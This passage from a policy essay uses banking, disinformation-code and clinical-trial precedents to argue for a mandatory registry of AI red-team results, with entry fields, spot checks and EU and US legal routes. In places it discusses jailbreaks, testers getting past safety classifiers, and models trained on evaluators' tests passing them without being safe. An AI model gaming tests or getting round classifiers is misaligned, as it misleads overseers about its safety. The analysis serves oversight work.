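Some kind of testing duty was likely even without TIBER-EU, since supervisors were asking for a legal basis in 2019. But they had also asked the Commission to study the matter "without a preference as to the specific testing framework", and several countries had schemes of their own. Legislators chose TIBER-EU partly to prevent national rules from diverging. Without it, they would have had to pick another scheme or write one, and would have been very unlikely to set a minimum of exactly 12 weeks.

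The ECB in turn revised the voluntary TIBER-EU framework at the start of 2025 to match the new rules (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). The framework is now mainly a manual for carrying out tests that the law requires. A large bank can still volunteer for an extra test, but according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), that test won't count towards the compulsory one.

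The financial case strongly supports the first and third premises, and it concerns red teaming itself. But central banks wrote TIBER-EU, whereas AI developers wrote their own safety frameworks, so it can't show what happens when a law adopts rules that the regulated firms designed. Almost seven years also passed between TIBER-EU and the legal duty to test, compared with only 14 months between the Seoul commitments and the EU code for AI. Red teaming was already better established for banks than for AI, and its results were easier to judge because testers either reached their target or didn't.

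There is less evidence on conduct. The ECB credits the voluntary tests with improving cyber resilience, but it doesn't compare institutions that ran tests with those that didn't. Test results are secret, for good reason. DORA has one clearer practical advantage. Its public test managers follow every phase of an attack and can refuse to attest to a poor test, while the AI Office normally learns how a developer tested its model from a report written afterwards.

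### The code that shrank before it gained legal force

The EU's disinformation code also moved from voluntary practice towards law, with a less encouraging result. Online platforms first agreed to it in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. It covers subjects such as fact-checking, political advertising and researchers' access to data. The signatories of the 2022 version intended from the start that it would become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

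Signing the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation is still voluntary, but since 1 July 2025 the largest platforms that sign have been subject to annual independent audits of whether they keep their commitments. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes the code as a benchmark for the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks. If an audit goes badly, the platform has a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. Refusing to take part without a good explanation may count against a platform.

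The code appears to meet the precursor test fully, since the text is the same, the signatories themselves asked for the change, and no other document could have filled the role. But in January 2025, just before the Commission endorsed the code, the platforms chose again which measures to accept and cut their commitments by 31 per cent, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The organisation counted 132 available measures, of which the average service accepted 77 in 2022 and 53 in 2025.

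| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |

X, owned by Elon Musk, stayed outside altogether, as Kroet (2025), in *Online platforms disinformation code going formal, but X is out*, reported.

Some of these withdrawals are defensible. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they ban such advertising. Even without counting any of the political advertising measures, the average falls by about 28 per cent. The steepest drop, 64 per cent, was in support for fact-checkers. LinkedIn withdrew from all fact-checking measures, saying they were out of proportion to its risks, although its own assessment had rated election-related risks as "high".

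American politics does not explain the cuts well. Meta announced in the same month that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, yet it cut its European commitments less than the others did, at least for the time being. Microsoft made the deepest cuts, and its subsidiary LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and objected that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. The terms had been vague since 2022, when no auditor was going to check compliance. This is good evidence that some firms promise less when a promise is about to become enforceable, and the same could happen with the frameworks California now enforces.

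TikTok made its remaining fact-checking commitments conditional on similar services doing the same. OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases follows much the same logic.

Compliance had been patchy before the change. Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed* reported that most major platforms had struggled to meet their fact-checking obligations in the first half of 2024. In the EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), fact-checkers complained that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories.

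EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, objects that the code never defines success, even though platforms report how many posts they labelled and how many accounts they banned. A platform that prevented ten harmful incidents may have stopped all of them or only a tenth, so the count alone doesn't show how well it did. Red-team reports have the same weakness when they list the jailbreaks a company fixed without estimating how many remain.

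The code's reports do give outsiders some useful information. Democracy Reporting International notes that the reports were the only place where platforms disclosed how many researchers had applied for data and how many they had turned down.

AI developers have less room to retreat the way LinkedIn did. Platforms could accept the disinformation code measure by measure, whereas a developer must accept or reject the whole safety chapter of the AI code. A developer that leaves still has to test its models under Article 55. But it can weaken its own risk tiers, and nobody outside the AI Office could produce a table like the one above.

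### What happened when medicine made registration a duty

Clinical trials are the best-measured precedent for a compulsory registry. Drug companies used to publish flattering trials and withhold others, which gave doctors a distorted view of the evidence. If every trial is publicly registered before it starts, readers can at least tell which results are missing.

Law sometimes comes before voluntary practice, as it did with clinical trial registration. In 1997 the US Congress ordered a registry for trials on serious or life-threatening conditions, which opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov, but many sponsors largely ignored the requirement. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, with a deadline of September 2005 for registering those already under way. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the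 registry grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October.

No law had changed in those five months. The journals could not fine anyone, but researchers complied because they needed to publish. In 2007 Congress extended the legal duty to most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase, and required sponsors to post many of the results within a year of finishing the trial.

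Compliance with the duty to report results was poor at first. Anderson and colleagues (2015), also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law. Sponsors had reported results on time for 13 per cent of them. A more detailed regulation took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported 41 per cent within the year and 64 per cent overall. The regulator could fine offenders more than 10,000 dollars a day, but had not yet fined anyone.

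These numbers partly support the fourth premise. Conduct seems to have improved once the duty was clearer, although the two studies selected their trials differently, so the gap between 13 and 41 per cent is only a rough measure. Even so, more than a third of the results were still missing from a public registry, possibly because nobody enforced the law's large fines.

The journals succeeded in getting trials registered, which takes little time and happens before anyone knows the result. Reporting results takes more work, and the results may be embarrassing, so the journals' success doesn't show that private pressure works better than law. AI developers would face the same difference between announcing a planned red-team exercise and filing what it found.

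The trials case also fits the precursor test less well than banking does. The same government library ran the registry throughout, so the second condition holds. But the first legal duty came before the journals' rule, and Congress had other reasons to act in 2007. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, alleging that it hid unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. A few months later Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. After these scandals, Congress might well have extended the registry even if the journals had done nothing.

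### Incidents as the rival explanation

Disasters may be what produces binding rules, and prior practice may only be what lawmakers have available when they write them. The events of 2026 offer some support for this. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview led the White House to consider requiring permission for new models, and one of the drafts in Congress would make developers liable for events like the attack on Hugging Face. Years of voluntary frameworks had not led to anything as strict.

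The timing of the earlier laws is harder to explain by a major incident. California passed SB 53 ten months before the Hugging Face hack, and the EU code is older still. No comparable incident preceded either. DORA's testing rules also did not result from a single major bank hack. Supervisors asked for a legal basis because countries were building different schemes and cross-border banks faced duplicate tests.

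Incidents are not enough to produce a law either. By early December 2026, more than four months after the hack, none of the three major proposals in Congress had become law.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile if lawmakers mostly act in response to incidents and base the content of the law on prior practice. In June 2026, for example, American officials had to act before they had a suitable rule, and they used export controls to demand a block on foreign users. A mature standard for testing safeguards would have given them something more precise to demand.

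Within weeks of the Hugging Face hack, by contrast, OpenAI proposed that California require the kind of monitoring that the company was already strengthening. If legislators adopt that idea, both explanations will be partly right, because the hack will have changed the company's practice and the text of the law will be based on that practice.

This makes it difficult to treat incidents and voluntary practice as separate causes. A company can rewrite its rules in two weeks, while a legislature needs months, so after most incidents lawmakers will have some new voluntary practice to copy. To see whether they needed it, one would have to look for rules that no company had tried, such as the proposed liability for unintended actions. Developers' frameworks describe how to prevent harm to third parties, but none of the leading ones commits the developer to compensating them.

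## What a mandatory registry of red-team results would require

Large developers will soon file much of what a registry of red-team results would contain, but in separate documents for separate authorities. Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion has signed the EU code of practice and releases a model in the EU, California and New York on 1 March 2027. The model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is thirty times the EU's compute threshold and three times the two states' threshold.

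### One release under three laws

| Latest date | Document | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the company knows the model will pass 10^25 operations | Notification | European Commission | The model's name, once the Commission publishes its list |
| 1 January | Disclosure statement | New York's Department of Financial Services | The company's name on a list |
| Online before release | Safety framework under state law | Anyone | Everything except redactions |
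| 15 February | Safety framework under the EU code | AI Office, by 22 February | A summary, if "necessary" |
| 1 March | Release report for both states | Anyone | Everything except redactions |
| 1 March | Model Report, or an interim report | AI Office | A summary, if "necessary" |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, after an interim one | AI Office | A summary, if "necessary" |
| Every three months, unless the company arranges another schedule | Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services | Nothing |

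The framework for the AI Office will probably be due well before 15 February, because the code also requires it within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission. If the company trained the model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run took about 87 days and passed the EU threshold on the third day. The company would therefore have had to notify the Commission months before release.

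The company reports some facts in several documents. It gives its contact details to the Commission, to New York and to readers of its release report. It describes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in detail for the AI Office and in summary on its website. It sends its account of internal use to two state offices, and the Model Report includes some of the same information.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) indicates that one system card can serve as the release report in both New York and California, so reporting in both states involves little duplication. American and European documents are harder to combine because they cover different risks. In Kodama and Chen's list, only the EU code includes harmful manipulation, and only California's law includes an AI system committing murder, assault, extortion or theft by itself.

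The public may never see the detailed test results, the sample outputs, or how much time and access the evaluators had. None of the three laws expressly requires the company to report how many attacks its testers tried, even to a regulator.

### What the public should see

Attackers could use any working jailbreaks that a registry published, possibly against several companies' models. If the registry published nothing, customers and researchers would have to trust the regulator to notice a weak test.

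*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a developer trains its models and what training runs it plans. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, including red-team and bug-bounty results, as well as reports of near misses and safeguards. A government could then ask for more tests, and other developers could check their own models for any danger reported. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own.

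The scheme would spread knowledge of new attacks among people who can act on it but would do little to help a hospital choose a model. Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable advance. Red-team results have the same problem, because an account of how testers got past a classifier also reveals how the classifier works.

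Only some of a red-team result is dangerous to publish, though. A customer learns a lot from the number of testers and the days they spent, but an attacker learns little. A registry could therefore divide each entry into a public and a restricted part. The documentation form in the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the EU code, already marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

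### A common format for different methods

Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, so a registry could hardly prescribe one method. It could more easily standardize how companies report the attacks they chose, but even a simple success rate depends on how testers count attempts and successes.

Suppose testers give a model 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 80 per cent if refusals count as successes, 30 per cent if they count as failures, and 60 per cent if the testers leave them out. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. That is the cautious choice in a test of dangerous abilities, but in a test of safeguards a refusal is the result the developer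 wants.

Martino Lena argues that such decisions look technical but involve a judgement about which error is worse. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers make these decisions, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could see which companies were outliers and challenge their reasons.

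Another of her examples is Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A registry of test results would have no entry for a test that never took place, so the taxonomy would add something the results lack. But she doesn't say what counts as a good justification, and companies could fill dozens of boxes with stock phrases. For red teaming, a short list of rules for counting refusals, partial answers and repeated attempts would be more useful.

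### Who would check the entries

No authority could repeat every test, but spot checks can deter false entries if the penalty is large enough. Suppose officials repeat the tests behind 3 of a company's 20 entries each year, and a repeat always exposes a false entry. A single false entry then has a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year. Under California's maximum fine of one million dollars, the expected fine is 150,000 dollars, possibly less than the cost of a serious red-team exercise. Under the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, the expected fine for the company in the example would be nine million dollars.

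Employees can expose false entries without repeating any tests, because they know how long they worked. California requires large developers to give risk staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. Kodama and Chen add that since August 2026, EU law has also protected employees from retaliation if it governs their contracts.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A company might run ten exercises and file only the nine that went well. In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper on AI regulation that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, which could expose such omissions. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), these experts could join developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister,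 pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had also called for independent outside experts in development and testing, but Tanács argued that governments could not rely on voluntary promises.

An expert inside the company would probably hear about an exercise it had not reported. But the proposal has serious drawbacks. More people would have access to unreleased models, and officials who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook. The proposed power to stop development also goes far beyond what a registry needs. Clinical-trial registries deal with omissions more simply, by recording a trial before it starts. Developers could likewise open an entry before each planned exercise and explain why they abandoned any that they did not complete. Red-teamers often change their plans as they learn, so the early entry should record only the model, the risk, the testers and the dates.

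### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers find flaws that companies miss, but a company can close their accounts or take them to court. The EU code forbids signatories to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, evaluators must not:

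- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings as threats
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure.

Signatories also may not train their models on an evaluator's tests without permission. Otherwise, a model could learn to pass those particular tests, which would then reveal little about its safety.

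This protection appears in the rules for evaluators who have been given access by a signatory, and the signatory sets the criteria for choosing them. It does not clearly cover a student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account. It is also a commitment in a voluntary code, so a tester might not be able to enforce it in court.

Outside testers have less protection in the United States. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, allows prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A test for discriminatory answers may not count as security research.

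Developers reasonably worry that an attacker caught in the act will claim to be a researcher. A registry could help distinguish the two. The law could protect anyone who met conditions like the code's, filed the finding before publishing it and waited for a fixed period. Filing first would do little harm to a genuine tester but would reveal the flaw an attacker wanted to exploit.

### What small developers would pay

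If an entry costs 200,000 dollars in staff time, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for the company in the example but 4 per cent for a start-up with five million dollars in revenue. The EU code already lets small signatories put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help in giving evaluators access.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford, however. At two dollars per chip-hour, the training run in the example would cost about 420 million dollars. A start-up that raised this much from investors could pay for a registry entry even if it had no sales. A run that only just reached the EU threshold would cost about 14 million dollars, so lighter requirements make more sense for its developer. The registry could excuse small developers from long explanations but still require them to report how much they tested and what they found, since their models may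 be as dangerous as a large company's.

### Using one filing in several markets

Developers would save work if New York accepted an entry filed in Brussels. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, but this power would not cover a European filing.

The incident report forms would be fairly easy to combine. Morrison Foerster lists four items in a New York report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU code's initial report has seven, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A developer could take most of the New York report from the European one. However, for a cybersecurity breach reportable in both places, New York's 72-hour deadline could fall before the EU's five-day deadline.

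Recognising red-team results would be more difficult. The authority would have to trust checks by foreign officials, and the registry entry might be incomplete. Signatories must give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws". An American company could therefore have to withhold from the AI Office classified test results that US officials had seen. Authorities could reach a workable compromise by accepting the same basic facts, such as the version tested and the days spent, and judging separately whether the testing was adequate.

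### A minimal entry

The table shows what an entry for the example release might contain, with invented figures.

| Field | Public part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Company staff and one named outside evaluator | Qualifications and contract terms |
| Version | Public release of 1 March 2027 | Identifiers of all versions tested |
| Access and safeguards | Staff tested with classifiers on, the evaluator with them on and off | How the classifiers work, and what testers knew about them |
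| Duration | 8 testers, 20 business days, 12,000 attempts | Complete test log |
| Methods | 40 strategies, by people and programs, with partial answers counted as successes | Prompts and scripts |
| Successes | 3 jailbreaks, each from a different strategy | Working examples and random samples |
| Fixes | 2, both tested again | The changes, and the results of the new tests |
| Still open | 1 jailbreak | What it exposes, and which other models may share it |

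The company would open the entry before testing, complete it by the release date, and file a separate entry for any version with different safeguards. Much of the restricted part would come from the Model Report. The public part would fit on one page and include figures that system cards often omit, such as the share of attack strategies that worked. If 3 of 40 strategies worked, readers would see a 7.5 per cent success rate, whereas the same result reported as three jailbreaks in 12,000 attempts would sound much more reassuring.

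### When several developers share the open flaw

Suppose the outside evaluator discovers on 10 March that the remaining jailbreak also works on models from two other developers. Those developers might never hear of the flaw, because the minimal entry describes one company's model and its restricted part is confidential.

Under Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule, the two developers would receive the information only if they took part in the scheme. This gives developers a good reason to join, but if one of the two stayed out, its users would remain exposed to the flaw. Warnings about a specific flaw should therefore go to every affected developer, whether or not it contributes. They could be sent through FLARE-AI, the proposed common reporting form.

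The public parts would also mislead readers. The company in the example would show one open jailbreak, while its competitors would show none because they had never tried that attack. The registry could correct this by listing the flaw under the same number in all three entries and requiring each developer to test for it within, say, ten business days. A company would then not look worse for having searched harder.

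If the same flaw number appeared in three public entries on the same day, attackers would know that one technique worked on all three models. The number should stay in the restricted part of the registry until the developers have had time to repair the flaw, and public counts of open flaws could change only on fixed quarterly dates. Customers might then wait up to three months for a warning, so the regulator would need the power to publish one sooner if attackers were already using the flaw.

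If one of the models had downloadable weights, the registry could not wait for every developer to finish its repairs, because that model's developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. The registry would need a deadline for disclosing that the flaw exists. The EU code normally limits delays to an evaluator's publication to 30 business days, which would end on 21 April, ignoring public holidays. The working attack could stay restricted for longer.

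### Legal routes in the EU

The simplest European route is to revise the code of practice, which is also how Martino Lena would introduce her taxonomy. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. A revised code could require companies to report the number of attempts, use a standard entry and make part of it public. But it would bind only companies that signed it, and some might leave rather than publish their results.

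The Commission could bind Meta and other providers that have not signed the code of practice by amending Annex XI through a delegated act, which Article 53 of the AI Act allows without a new law. Providers would then have to record the number of red-team attempts in their technical files, but they would still hand over the files only on request. Binding common rules under Article 56 might also set a filing date, but only if the AI Office first found the code inadequate.

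A compulsory public part of the registry would probably need an amendment to the AI Act, because Article 55 requires authorities to keep providers' submissions confidential. Hungary's safety teams would also need new legislation, at least for the power to stop training. The AI Office can already evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the market, but these powers do not amount to a general power to halt a training run in California.

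### Legal routes in the United States

New York could create much of the registry without a new statute. The new office that administers the RAISE Act can issue regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency", according to the law's text as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A rule could require large developers to file the minimal entry and publish its first column. The office could fund this work with the levy on large developers described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

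The act concerns catastrophic risk, so the office could hardly use the rule to demand red-team results on bad medical advice. The office's power to require reports probably does not include a power to require tests. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to allow a similar rule, because that law gives no state agency an equally broad power to add reporting duties.

At the federal level, a president could again demand red-team results under the Defense Production Act, but a successor could cancel the order. Federal agencies could also require a registry entry before buying a company's models, which would give major suppliers a reason to file but would not bind developers that sell nothing to the government. A lasting national registry with public entries and fines would need an act of Congress. All three frontier AI proposals before Congress call for a regulator, which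 could run the registry if Congress gave it the power to demand entries.
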